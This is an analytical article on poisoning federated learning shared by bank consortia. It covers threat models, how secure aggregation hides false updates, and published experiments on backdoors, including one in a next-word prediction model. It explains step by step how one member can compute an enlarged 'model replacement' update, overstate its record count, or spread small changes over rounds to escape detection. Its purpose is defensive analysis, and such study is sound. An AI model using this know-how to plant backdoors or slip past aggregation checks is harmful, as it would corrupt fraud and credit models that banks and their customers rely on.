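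*FLASHE* (2021) describes homomorphic encryption as the de facto technique for protecting cross-silo training in industry, but an inefficient one. A few banks can handle the overhead more easily than a million phones could.

This method may reveal even less to the server than pairwise masks do. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) considers consortia in which the server may not have access to the shared model at all. In the example, the banks would decrypt the total of −33 among themselves, and the server would have no sign that anything strange had happened. Any check of the shared model would then be up to the banks.

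NIST also describes secure enclaves, the kind of protected hardware that Swift's design uses. They hide the updates from the computer's owner without heavy cryptography, but the banks have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### What the total still reveals

Hiding individual updates protects customers less when few banks take part. Each bank knows its own update and can work out the total from the change in the shared model. In a consortium of two, either bank can subtract its own update from the total to get the other's. In a consortium of three, two banks can combine their updates to find the third's in the same way. Five or ten banks give better protection if most of them don't collude.

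Some parameters may also concern only one bank. Suppose the model has a parameter for payments to a small country, and only bank D has customers who send money there. The other banks' updates for this parameter are zero, so the total is D's update. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes this weakness and proposes revealing an element of the total only if enough participants contributed to it.

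The trained model can also leak data. NIST's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* distinguishes attacks on updates from attacks on the trained model, which can memorise training data. Secure aggregation protects only the updates. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi note that it doesn't reliably stop membership inference, so designers usually combine it with differential privacy.

### Three levels of sight

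How well a consortium can respond to a false update depends on what the server can inspect. Four responses matter here. A label audit compares the labels a bank trained on with that bank's records. An outlier filter searches for updates unlike the others. Attribution identifies which bank sent a harmful update, and exclusion keeps that update out of the shared model.

| The server sees | Label audit | Outlier filter | Attribution | Exclusion |
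|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and updates | Yes, within the limits of the bank's files | Yes | To a bank, sometimes to particular records | Single records, an update or a bank |
| Updates only | No | Yes | To a bank | An update or a bank |
| Only the sum | No | Only for the total | No | Only the whole round |

If the server's operator in the example had access to the data and the updates, it would see C's −40 and could check C's records for the cause. It might find that an employee had relabelled 300 frauds as honest payments, in which case it could have the labels corrected and ask C to train again. If nothing in the records explained the −40, C must have sent an update that it did not compute from them. A bank that trains a model on its own data has roughly this level of access, but the law and the banks' commercial caution usually prevent a consortium's server from having it.

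If the server sees only the updates, it has 2, 5 and −40. The last stands out, so the server can leave it out of the average or give it less weight. Some filters don't rely on comparing banks with each other. *GuardFed* (2025) describes one, FLTrust, in which the server trains a model on a small trusted data set and checks whether each bank's update points in a similar direction to its own. But the server still cannot tell whether C is lying or is the only corporate bank in the group. If C is the only corporate bank, excluding it would remove knowledge that the others lack.

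If the server receives only the sum, it gets −33. It can test the new shared model and reject the round if the model has become worse, but that also discards the honest updates from A and B. If C keeps doing this, the server must keep rejecting rounds, so one bank can stop the training altogether.

The server might try to find the culprit by leaving out one bank at a time. With all three banks the total is −33, and without C it is 7. The difference, −40, identifies C, but it is also C's exact update, which secure aggregation is supposed to hide. If the banks retrained for each attempt, the difference would only estimate C's update. Identifying the culprit more precisely from totals alone therefore reveals more about its update.

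*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) offers a cautious version of this idea. Participants test the shared model on their own data and report the size of its errors. If the model has become worse, the server lowers the reputation of those who trained it, and it picks the participants with the best reputations for the next round. The server doesn't need to see individual updates. This method suits phones, because a different group trains in each round and a repeat offender gradually stands out. But when the same five banks train in every round, a bad result lowers all five reputations equally. A dishonest bank can also misreport the model's errors.

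None of these levels is enough to establish whether the labels are true, because the payment record usually cannot confirm that a payment the bank marked "not fraud" was honest. An auditor with full access might see that a customer sent 9,000 euros to a new payee and that the bank recorded no complaint. The payment could be honest, or it could be a fraud that the victim has not noticed, or one where an insider deleted the complaint. To tell these apart, the auditor would have to ask the customer, the receiving bank or the police.

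Honest banks also label their data differently. One may flag an account after a single odd transfer and another only after an investigation, depending on how much risk each accepts. An auditor's finding that two banks treat identical payments differently is therefore poor evidence of tampering on its own.

### The UK-US prize challenges

In 2022 the British and American governments launched a pair of prize competitions for privacy-preserving federated learning, with one track on financial crime. The organisers asked teams in that track to detect anomalous payments in synthetic data (PETs Prize Challenges, *Financial Crime Prevention Technical Brief*, 2022). One node held Swift's payments, and between one and ten others held the banks' account data, such as whether an account was new or frozen.

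The brief told the teams to concentrate on inference attacks, including membership inference. It said that "participating organizations can be trusted" but still asked teams to consider malicious participants because, for example, an intruder could take over part of a bank's infrastructure. Of the 100 points for a working solution, 35 were for privacy, 20 for accuracy and 20 for efficiency and scalability. The rest were for adaptability, usability and innovation, and there was no category for resistance to poisoning. In the last phase, red teams attacked the best solutions, and judges scored the red teams on how thoroughly they broke the privacy claims.

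The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data Pipeline Challenges of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) confirms that the data in the challenges was clean, followed an agreed format and contained no poisoned records. The organisers did not require solutions to withstand participants who broke the protocol or submitted poisoned data, although some resisted certain kinds of malicious behaviour. According to NIST, two of the winning teams used secure aggregation and three used homomorphic encryption with a solution to the key problem.

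The organisers gave teams points for hiding information but none for catching a false update, and a team risked losing points if it exposed more information to make such checks possible. Putting privacy first was sensible for two governments trying to persuade banks and regulators that joint training was safe for customers, since banks that fear a leak will not take part.

The organisers were aware of poisoning. They mentioned compromised banks in the brief, and the 2024 post discusses at length how privacy protection makes malicious participants hard to detect. But the competition did not measure how the winning systems performed under attack, so the results do not show that they would fail. Adding a few poisoned records to the data would not have settled this. The organisers had distributed the data identically among the participants, so honest updates would have resembled each other far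 more than they do among real banks. A filter could have done well in the competition and still have mistaken an honest corporate bank for an attacker.

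## Who could poison a banking consortium's model

Every consortium has to decide whom it is guarding against before it can choose a defence. Security researchers do this with a threat model, which sets out who the attacker might be, what they want, what they know and what they can change. The organisers of the prize challenges told teams that they could trust the participating banks, but also asked them to consider an intruder inside one of them.

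### Possible attackers

A harmful update may be an accident. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) proposes a framework for banks and hospitals that allows for participants sending arbitrarily wrong updates because of a local fault, poisoned data or a compromised computer. If a bank exports its payments in cents instead of euros, every amount it trains on is a hundred times too large, and its update could damage the shared model. An attacker who sent a harmful update deliberately could claim to have made the same kind of mistake.

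A bank's management might also send false updates on purpose, and it can change anything in the bank's systems. An employee acting alone can change less, and how much depends on the job. A fraud analyst who closes cases can relabel payments but may never see the model, while the engineer who runs the training can alter the update itself. An intruder using stolen accounts can do whatever those accounts permit.

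A software supplier could affect more banks than any of these attackers, because several banks may run its product. Roth and colleagues' five simulated banks all used NVIDIA's FLARE framework. Someone who slipped malicious code into a product like this could alter every bank's update at once. *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection* allows for an attacker who controls some of the banks but assumes that enough of the others in each group stay honest. A compromised supplier could break that assumption in every group.

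### What they might want

A laundering gang would want the model to let certain transfers pass. Kennedy and colleagues give the example of a model that consistently ignores suspicious activity linked to the attacker's account number. A backdoor could also respond to a combination of ordinary transaction details, such as a particular amount leaving a dormant account at a particular hour.

The shared model makes a corrupt employee more useful to such a gang. In the earlier example, the money passes through mules at bank B and ends up at bank E. An employee the gang has bribed at bank B could tamper with B's own controls, but that would help the gang only at B. By planting a backdoor in the shared model, the same employee could also help get the money past the checks at bank E, where the gang has nobody.

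An attacker might poison a credit model to favour certain borrowers. *When AI Meets Wall Street* points out that financial models' outputs often trigger approvals or blocks automatically, with little chance for a person to step in. The banks might discover the bad approvals only when the loans default, months or years later.

A competitor might want to make the model worse. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an attack lowers a model's accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82%. The victim may never notice, because it has not seen the 85% and assumes the lower figure is the best the model can do. But in a consortium, the saboteur receives the same weakened model as everyone else. To benefit, it would need a better model of its own or a target that mainly hurts its rival, such as a particular kind of fraud. For instance, a retail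 bank could make the shared model worse at spotting forged invoices.

### What they know and can change

Companies that pool their data only hand over records. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) notes that participants in federated learning see the model during training and can send back any update they like.

A member bank receives the current model in every round, whereas a compromised phone receives it only when the server selects it. A dishonest bank can therefore test a planned update on its own customers' data before sending it. It cannot see the other banks' records, and Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that an attacker could. But it can work out the other banks' combined update, which in a small consortium gives it a fair idea of what honest training produced.

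An attacker with full control of a bank's systems can change the training data, the training code, the finished update and the declared number of records. Corrupted data reaches the server as an update, so *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* treats data poisoning as a special case of tampering with updates. Tampering with updates directly allows more, because some updates could not result from any data. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its slope with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, so no training data can produce a slope of 7, but an attacker who writes the update directly can enter 7.

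Data poisoning is therefore weaker, but more people can do it. At a large bank, hundreds of employees might handle fraud cases while only a few run the training.

An attacker can gain more influence over the average by overstating its number of records, without changing its update. Suppose ten banks hold 100,000 records each, so each has a weight of 10%. If one declares 900,000, it gets half the total weight. A consortium can prevent this by fixing or capping the weights in advance, which is easier for banks than for phones because the banks know roughly how large the other members are.

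| Attacker | Can change | Receives the shared model | Reach among ten banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest management | Data, code, update, declared size | Yes | One bank |
| Fraud analyst | Labels | Usually not | Part of one bank's data |
| Engineer who runs the training | Code, update, declared size, often data | Yes | One bank |
| Intruder | Depends on the stolen accounts | Depends on the stolen accounts | One bank, or more after further break-ins |
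| Software supplier | Code, and through it the update | Through its software | Up to all ten |

### One bank in ten

Researchers usually express an attacker's strength as the percentage of participants it controls. Shejwalkar and colleagues criticise earlier work for assuming 20% to 50%. For Google's phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. They estimate that an attacker could realistically corrupt the data on at most 0.1% of devices and tamper directly with the updates of at most 0.01%.

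In a consortium of ten banks, one compromised bank is 10% of the participants. Even in a consortium of a hundred, it would be 1%, a hundred times the estimate for direct tampering with phones.

The compromised bank also takes part in every round. In one of Shejwalkar and colleagues' simulations, the server picked 50 of 34,000 participants in each of 500 rounds. If 0.01% of the participants are compromised, that is three or four of them, and the server picks one about once in 200 rounds, or two or three times in the whole training run. A compromised bank would contribute to all 500 rounds, so the honest banks would have no round without it in which to repair the damage.

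Having few members also helps the banks. In federated learning across phones, an attacker can join under many false identities (a Sybil attack). This is very difficult in a consortium that admits only licensed banks and checks who they are. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024), which presents an attack that relies on fake participants, acknowledges that both this attack and existing ones are harder to carry out against verified banks or hospitals. It leaves a realistic threat model for such institutions to future work.

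### An experiment with 50 organisations

Shejwalkar and colleagues, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, went further and concluded that poisoning poses little risk to cross-silo training. They based this on an experiment and an argument that dealt with different attacks.

In the experiment, 50 organisations trained a model together, all joining every round. Each organisation held data from the same number of users, as a bank holds its customers' payment data. Some of these users were attackers, who each supplied a hundred times as much data as an average user, with false labels, to make the shared model worse overall. The server used plain averaging.

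The researchers either spread the attackers evenly across organisations or concentrated them in a few. With 50 attackers, for example, each organisation might have one, or a single organisation might have all 50.

The attacks had almost no effect, whether the attackers were spread across organisations or concentrated in some of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues show this in a graph and describe the impact as negligible, but give no figures in the text. They explain that honest users outnumbered the attackers within each organisation in the first case, and that honest organisations outnumbered corrupted ones in the second.

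That is good evidence that a few customers could not ruin a large consortium's model by feeding their banks bad data. It applies less well to a small consortium with a corrupt member, because one fully corrupted bank out of five is 20% of the participants, compared with 2% for one organisation out of 50.

How much honest organisations dilute an attack also depends on how the server weights each organisation. Suppose there are 50 organisations with 50 users each, and every user in one of them is an attacker who supplies a hundred times the normal amount of data. That organisation then holds as much data as 5,000 ordinary users, while the other 49 have 2,450 users between them. The corrupted organisation has 2% of the weight if every organisation counts equally, but 67% if the server weights them by number of records, as plain averaging among banks normally does. The paper's explanation fits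 equal weights. Shejwalkar and colleagues do recommend limiting how much data each participant can contribute, which they found very effective against data poisoning in their phone simulations.

The experiment did not cover backdoors, which a gang that wants a few transfers to pass would choose. According to an appendix in the same paper, simple label flipping can plant a backdoor even in systems with advanced defences, although it fails to make the model worse in general. The experiment also did not use financial data; the paper's data sets contain handwritten characters, photographs and shopping records.

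### The contract argument

Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test model poisoning among organisations because they considered it impractical. To keep sending crafted updates, an attacker would have to break into a large company and stay there for a long time. Banks use professionally maintained software and are bound by contract to the other participants. Several parties would have to collude and risk a breach of contract, or one would have to hack another and risk prosecution. They argue that large data breaches do not show such an attack is easy, because those break-ins are brief and the thieves steal information without changing the infrastructure.

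Attackers who control many phones could make money more directly than by poisoning a model, for example by stealing passwords or demanding ransoms. An intruder with deep access to a bank might likewise prefer to steal money at once instead of corrupting a model and hoping to profit later.

In the paper's results, a single model-poisoning participant under plain averaging stopped all further learning as soon as the server selected it. Rare selection protected the phone network. A consortium that includes every bank in every round has no such protection, so under plain averaging it is safe only if nobody ever sends a poisoned update.

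Later papers have sometimes treated the argument as a finding. Huang and colleagues write that poisoning has a minor impact on cross-silo training. They appear to be referring to this experiment, but they don't mention that it covered only data poisoning. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) rules out model poisoning among organisations because it assumes that they are trustworthy, have signed contracts and protect their servers well.

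Contracts probably make attacks by a bank's management rare. A bank has a licence and a reputation to lose, and few gains from sabotage would justify risking them. But a contract deters only people who expect to be caught, and secure aggregation makes it hard to tell which bank sent a false update. Even if the other banks identify the sender, they would have to show that it meant to cause harm and had not made an honest mistake, such as entering amounts in cents instead of euros.

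A contract between banks does even less to deter a bribed employee or an intruder, because both are already breaking the law. Neither needs an accomplice at a second bank, because one bank's update is enough. Maintained software makes an intruder's work harder but does not stop an engineer whose job includes running it. Audits and software that can prove it has not been altered guard more directly against tampering by such an engineer.

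An intruder may not have to stay long. In Roth and colleagues' simulation, most of the improvement came within three to five rounds, so a whole training run could be short. But banks would have to retrain a fraud model regularly as criminals change their methods, and honest retraining might remove what an attacker had planted.

### Reasons for honest banks to exaggerate

The contract argument also assumes that members want the best shared model. In *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, Dorner, Konstantinov and colleagues (2023) modelled firms competing for the same customers as a game in which each firm chooses what to send and gains if its rivals' models are worse. They analysed two tasks, estimating an average in a single round and training a simple model over many rounds. With a natural range of choices open to them, rational firms distorted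 their updates so strongly that nobody learned anything useful.

Dorner and colleagues also designed incentives that make honesty the better choice and produce results almost as good as full cooperation. Their work therefore supports improving banks' current contracts rather than relying on them as they are.

How closely a consortium resembles the game depends on what its model does. Banks compete less over fraud than over lending, though Isabel Schmidt of BNY, in Swift's announcement of its trial results, praised the cooperative for "bringing competitive organizations together". If bank E becomes better at catching launderers, bank B's mules become less useful to the gang, and both banks benefit. But if bank E becomes better at judging borrowers, it can win the good ones and leave bank B with the rest. A credit consortium therefore has more reason than a fraud consortium to worry about its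 own members' motives.

*Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) argues that differences between participants' data are enough to give them a reason to distort their updates, even if none of them wants to harm the others. Suppose a retail bank would do best with a value of 2 for some parameter and a corporate bank with a value of 6. If both report honestly and count equally, the shared model gets 4, which suits neither. The retail bank could report −2 instead, which brings the average down to 2. The corporate bank could answer with 14 to bring it up to 6, and the retail bank with −10 to bring it back to 2. If they keep going, the shared model becomes useless to both.

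A contract could forbid a bank from deliberately skewing its update, but the ban would be hard to enforce. A bank can shift its update by choosing which records to train on or how long to train, and every such choice might have an innocent explanation.

### Tests with sampled participants

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026) is a second study of poisoning under realistic conditions and, unlike the first, it included direct tampering with updates. Between 1% and 10% of the 100 participants were malicious, and the server picked ten participants at random in each round. The server used plain averaging and no defence against poisoning.

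The researchers simulated differences in the participants' data, computing power and connections, and compared these tests with idealised ones in which the data was evenly spread and the devices were reliable. They used six data sets, two each of images, text and tables. They measured how often a backdoor worked over the last tenth of the training rounds, because an attack that succeeds in the final round may have failed in the one before.

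In the idealised tests, several backdoors worked almost every time on many data sets. Under realistic conditions, the results varied widely and were often unstable. On hospital records, three of the four attacks tested became much less effective. On shopping records, one attack worked well at a particular share of malicious participants, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same share, which an operator would notice. Adding more attackers did not reliably make the backdoors more effective.

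Several backdoors remained strong on images and text, and one kept working on the hospital records regardless of the share of attackers. That backdoor targets unusual inputs that honest participants are unlikely to have in their training data. This is worrying for banks because a payment with an odd combination of features might be such an input. Chen and colleagues also implemented untargeted attacks but reported only the backdoor results because the others were incomplete.

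The study is about phones and similar devices. Several obstacles that weakened the attackers in it would not exist in a consortium where every bank joins every round.

| Obstacle for the attacker | When the server picks 10 of 100 participants | When all ten banks join |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into a round | To be 99% sure of at least four attackers in a round, 71 of the 100 must be compromised | Every compromised bank is always in |
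| Attacking five rounds in a row | A chance of 1 in 100,000 for any one participant | Certain |
| Controlling enough participants | 1% to 10% in the tests | 10% with one bank; 20% in a consortium of five |
| Slow computers and bad connections | May cause an attacker to miss rounds | Rarely matter |
| No access to honest updates | Remains | Partly lapses, since a bank can work out the others' combined update |
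| Differences in data | Remain | Remain |
| Visible loss of accuracy | Remains | Remains |

Differences between banks may still weaken a backdoor, as they did in the tests, and a clumsy attack will still show up in the shared model's accuracy. But Chen and colleagues attribute much of the attackers' trouble to random selection, a protection the consortium lacks.

They also excluded attackers who enlarge their update so that it dominates the average. One reason was that more than half of the industrial platforms they examined do not offer secure aggregation, so the server could see the oversized update. That reason also doesn't apply to a system like Swift's, where the server sees only the sum. Their other reason, which does apply to banks, was that enlarged updates noticeably reduce the model's ordinary accuracy.

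Neither study tested a group of five or ten members in which one sends a crafted update every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues included every organisation in each round but tested only corrupted data. Chen and colleagues did test crafted updates, but with only a sample of the participants in each round.

### Defences in the available software

Chen and colleagues also surveyed 14 software platforms for federated learning, nine from industry and five from universities. All 14 offer at least one technique for protecting privacy, but only three list a defence against poisoning: IBM's platform, Alibaba's FedScope and the academic system Flower. Their defences include Krum, a robust aggregation rule that keeps only the update closest to the others.

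WeBank's platform, FATE, is among the 11 without a listed defence, although it offers secure aggregation and homomorphic encryption. Shejwalkar and colleagues had earlier written that working applications, including WeBank's credit-risk system, combined updates only by averaging. The survey does not include NVIDIA's FLARE.

If the table lists no defence for a platform, a consortium that uses the software as supplied will usually get plain averaging, though a bank could add its own check. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers avoid the published defences because they are complex and need extra computing power or infrastructure. Comparing updates from ten banks would take little computing power. The harder problem is that rules like Krum need access to each update, which secure aggregation prevents.

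Even careful work on bank data sometimes confuses the two kinds of protection. Roth and colleagues assume that participants are honest and propose secure aggregation as the remedy for that assumption, but secure aggregation would still add a dishonest bank's update to the total.

### No documented attack on a live bank federation

A limited search of web pages and news reports up to early December 2026, which did not cover AI incident databases, found no documented poisoning attack on a deployed bank federation. In *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues (2025) promise examples from finance and other fields. Their abstract names no bank. It says the examples draw on documented incidents, academic research or industry reports, so the financial ones may be experiments.

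The lack of known poisoning cases is weak evidence that contracts and bank security keep attackers out. It would be stronger if many banks had trained models together on real customer data for years, but the largest public trial used artificial transactions. A successful backdoor would also be hard to notice, and a bank that found a false update would have little reason to tell the public.

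## How one bank's update can change the shared model

Under plain averaging, one bank can move the shared model to almost any values it chooses in a single round, without an accomplice or access to the server. It only has to work out which update, averaged with the others, produces the model it wants. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues introduced this attack, which they called model replacement, in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018). *CARVY-FL* (2026), a paper on defences, still takes a backdoor combined with model replacement as its main threat.

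### Solving the average for one update

The server calculates the new shared model G′ from the old model G, the updates u₁ to uₖ and their weights:

G′ = G + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₖuₖ

Let bank k be the attacker and X the model it wants all the banks to receive. It puts X in place of G′ and solves for its own update:

uₖ = (X − G − w₁u₁ − … − wₖ₋₁uₖ₋₁) / wₖ

To calculate the update it sends, the attacker takes the change it wants in the shared model, subtracts what the honest banks will contribute, and divides the result by its own weight in the average. A bank with a small weight has to send a larger update, but plain averaging doesn't limit an update's size.

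Suppose the server gives each of ten banks' updates a weight of 0.1, and one parameter of the shared model is at 0.50. Nine honest banks send +0.02 each. The tenth wants to move the parameter to 0.10, a change of −0.40, so the ten updates must add up to −4.00. Since the honest updates add up to 0.18, the attacker sends −4.18, which is 209 times the size of an honest update. The server then computes (−4.18 + 0.18) / 10 = −0.40.

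| What the tenth bank does | Update it sends | New value of the parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Trains honestly | +0.02 | 0.520 |
| Sends the change it wants, without enlarging it | −0.40 | 0.478 |
| Multiplies that change by ten | −4.00 | 0.118 |
| Also cancels the honest updates | −4.18 | 0.100 |

The attacker does not know the other banks' updates when it sends its own, but it hardly needs them. If it ignores them and sends −4.00, it still brings the parameter to 0.118. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that honest updates mostly cancel each other as training nears its end, so the attacker can calculate its update by dividing the change it wants by its weight.

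A real attacker does this for every parameter at once. To obtain X, a bank could train the current shared model, G, on its ordinary payments plus payments it wants the model to let through, such as transfers of a particular amount from dormant accounts, which it labels as honest. The resulting model lets those transfers through but treats other payments normally, so it still catches the usual frauds. The bank then multiplies the difference between X and G by ten. Averaging undoes the multiplication, so the other banks receive a model close to X.

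Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, measured how much a backdoor's success depends on the attacker multiplying its update. On each of four image data sets, one attacker took part in one round of training. When the attacker sent its update unchanged, the backdoor worked on between 0.07% and 2.69% of the images that should have triggered it, depending on the data set. When the attacker multiplied the update by 100, the backdoor worked on about 99% or more.

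### Declaring more records

An attacker that overstates its number of records needs a smaller update to have the same effect. In the earlier example, declaring 900,000 records instead of 100,000 raised one bank's weight from 0.1 to 0.5. The nine honest banks then contribute 0.01 together. To bring the parameter to 0.10, the attacker needs an update of −0.82, because 0.5 × (−0.82) + 0.01 = −0.40. This update is less conspicuous because it is 41 times the size of an honest one instead of 209 times.

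*Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) calls this a weight attack, and *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) calls it an inflation attack.

A bank can harm the shared model by overstating how much data it has, even if it doesn't craft a malicious update. In *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 participants, ten of whom trained in each round. One participant declared three times as much data as it had. Under plain averaging, the shared model's accuracy at recognising images fell by 2.58% and fluctuated more during training. Because the participants' data differed, the false count made the model fit one participant's data at the expense of the rest. Similarly, a corporate bank that tripled its count might make a fraud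 model worse for retail customers.

The simplest remedy is to give every participant the same weight. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, does this to stop attackers from exaggerating to gain influence. But equal weights give a small bank as much influence as a large one, so an intruder could target the bank with the weakest security without giving up any influence. Fixed weights based on the banks' published size would avoid both problems.

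### Why false data does less

A fraud analyst who relabels payments can change the average much less than an engineer who writes the update. The bank's software still computes the update by the normal procedure, which limits how far one round of training can move a parameter. No plausible set of payments would make ordinary training produce −4.18. If false labels changed the tenth bank's update from +0.02 to −0.10, the server would compute (−0.10 + 0.18) / 10 = 0.008, and the parameter would still rise, to 0.508.

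*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) compared data poisoning with model poisoning, using ten participants who all joined every round. The attacker's goal was to make the shared model misclassify one picture of a sandal. When a model trains on a single pool of data, about 50 mislabelled copies of an example can be enough to make it misclassify that example. In the federated setting, the attacker used 1,000 mislabelled copies, and the shared model still classified the sandal correctly.

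However, data poisoning can work if the attacker has enough rounds. Nguyen and colleagues also let an attacker join nine honest participants in each of 200 rounds and train on mislabelled images without enlarging its update. The backdoor's average success rate ranged from 86% to 99% across the four data sets. Their attacker taught the model to react to a pattern of pixels, which may be easier than making it misclassify one image of a sandal. It also had more rounds than the attacker in the experiments by Bhagoji and colleagues, which stopped after at most 40.

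In a consortium of ten banks, a corrupt analyst at one bank has the same share of every round. A short training run may protect the consortium better than the nine honest banks do. If training lasts only three to five rounds, as in Roth and colleagues' simulation, the analyst might not have time to plant a backdoor with updates that haven't been enlarged, but an enlarged update needs only one round.

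### The two experiments of 2018

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on two tasks. In the first, 100 participants, ten per round, trained a model to recognise images. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain cars as birds, and tried this with green cars, cars with racing stripes and cars in front of a striped wall. In the second, about 83,000 Reddit users, 100 per round, trained a model that suggests the next word. The attacker wanted it to complete a particular sentence with a chosen word, for example to call pasta from Astoria "delicious".

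In both tasks, each update had a weight of one hundredth, so the attacker multiplied its own by 100. This let one participant, in one round, plant a backdoor that worked almost 100% of the time immediately afterwards, without hurting accuracy on other inputs. Data poisoning failed to plant any backdoor under the same conditions. A single update could also carry ten backdoor sentences, each of which worked at least 90% of the time, while ordinary accuracy fell by less than 1%.

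The researchers also counted how many participants an attacker would need to control if it had to wait for the server to select them. In the word task, with about 80,000 participants, 8 attackers achieved a backdoor accuracy of 50%, averaged over 100 rounds, even though they could expect only about one selection between them in that time. Data poisoning needed 400 attackers for the same result according to the paper's introduction, or 2.5% of participants (about 2,000) according to its results section. By either figure, crafting the update made each attacker at least 50 times as effective as poisoning data did.

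Bhagoji and colleagues, from Princeton and IBM, studied a case closer to a banking consortium, with one attacker among ten participants who all join every round. The attacker could not see the others' updates. It trained a model to misclassify a chosen image of a sandal, then multiplied its update by ten to offset its one-tenth weight. After three rounds, the shared model classified the sandal as a sneaker with high confidence, and it still learned to classify other clothing well. The attack also worked on American census records, which resemble bank data more than pictures do. In that test, the model predicted whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, and the attack changed the prediction for only one person.

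Because this attacker took part in every round, it could also work out the others' last combined update and assume that their next one would be similar. Using this estimate raised the model's confidence in the wrong answer in the second round from 0.63 to 0.82. In the example of the ten banks, an attacker that had worked out an average update of +0.02 from the other nine in the previous round could send −4.18 instead of −4.00 to offset similar updates in the next.

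Bhagoji and colleagues wrote that Bagdasaryan and colleagues' method, replacing the whole model, works only when training is nearly complete. Bagdasaryan and colleagues replied that the effects of Bhagoji and colleagues' method fade so quickly that the attacker has to join every round. Both objections matter less in a consortium, because a member bank joins every round anyway and can tell from the shared model's progress when training is almost complete.

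### One large update or many small ones

An update 209 times the normal size is easy to notice if the server can inspect it. Bhagoji and colleagues found that the update from their simplest attack was also detectable, because it performed badly on test data and had unusual statistics. Bhagoji's and Bagdasaryan's teams each trained other updates to plant the backdoor while resembling honest ones. In most or nearly all rounds, these updates passed the checks the researchers tried.

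Under secure aggregation, the attacker does not have to be careful in this way. The server sees only the total, and averaging has already removed the enlargement from it. The attacker's remaining contribution is roughly the difference between X and G, which the attacker can keep small by choosing an X close to the current model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues conclude that secure aggregation makes their attack easier.

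The size of the update needed also depends on the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that rare trigger sentences need smaller updates than common ones. When they replaced "is" in the sentence about pasta with the much rarer "tastes", the required size fell by half, from 53.3 to 26.7. The model has learned little about rare inputs from honest data, so the attacker has less to undo. By the same logic, a gang would need a smaller update to plant a backdoor for an odd combination of amount, hour and account history than for ordinary salary payments.

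An attacker can also spread the change over many rounds. Suppose the honest updates for the parameter at 0.50 cancel out in each round. An attacker that sends −0.04 every round moves the parameter by −0.004 each time, or −0.40 after 100 rounds. Each of its updates is only twice the size of the honest updates in the earlier example. In practice, the honest banks would pull the parameter back as the model's errors grew, so the attacker would need somewhat larger updates. It would also have to keep pushing in the same direction, because updates that alternated between −0.04 and +0.04 would cancel out.

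*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* reports that earlier attacks undid much of their own damage. In its tests, two of them reversed the direction in which they pushed more than a third of the parameters from one round to the next for much of the training. The paper presents an untargeted attack, PoisonedFL, that avoids this. At the start, the attacker randomly picks a direction, up or down, for each parameter. The attacker keeps to those directions in every round and adjusts only the size of the updates. Even if a defence weakens the attack in each round, the effects that remain add up.

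The simulations had 1,200 genuine participants and 240 fake ones, and a tenth of them trained in each round. The researchers tested plain averaging and eight defences on each of five data sets, making 45 cases. The attack raised the model's error rate by 15.84 to 90.67 percentage points. In 29 cases, the model ended up little or no better than random guessing.

These results show how small changes accumulate, but they apply poorly to a banking consortium. It would not admit 240 fake banks, and its members would soon stop using a fraud detector that was no better than guessing. A gang would prefer a patient attack that left the model useful. In *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025), the attacker prepares one backdoored model in advance, and the participants it controls steer the shared model towards it over many rounds. This attack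 combines the fixed direction of PoisonedFL with the aim of model replacement.

### Whether a backdoor fades

Once the attacker stops, honest training may overwrite the parameters that produce the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that this happens quickly when the attacker attacks early in training, because the model is still learning patterns common to all participants and the honest updates are large. Backdoors planted near the end of training tended to last, because the honest updates mostly cancelled each other out.

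A backdoor also tends to last longer when its trigger is rare in the other participants' data. The backdoor for cars in front of striped walls lasted longer than the one for green cars, probably because green cars looked more like the cars in the honest participants' pictures. One of the poorer word backdoors, based on a common sentence, still worked for more than 20 rounds. A retail bank's training would soon correct a false pattern the model had learned about card payments, but it might never correct one about a type of trade-finance transfer that only the attacker's customers make.

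A fading backdoor can recover. In Nguyen and colleagues' single-round attacks, the backdoor had almost vanished after 100 honest rounds on three of the four data sets. On the fourth, CIFAR-10, it weakened for about 20 rounds and then recovered to nearly 70%. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had seen a similar recovery on CIFAR-10. They suggest that honest training first moves the model out of the small region where the attacker placed it, then often leads it back to a model that contains the backdoor. Even a bank that knew the trigger could therefore test the model while the backdoor was weak and wrongly conclude that the danger had passed.

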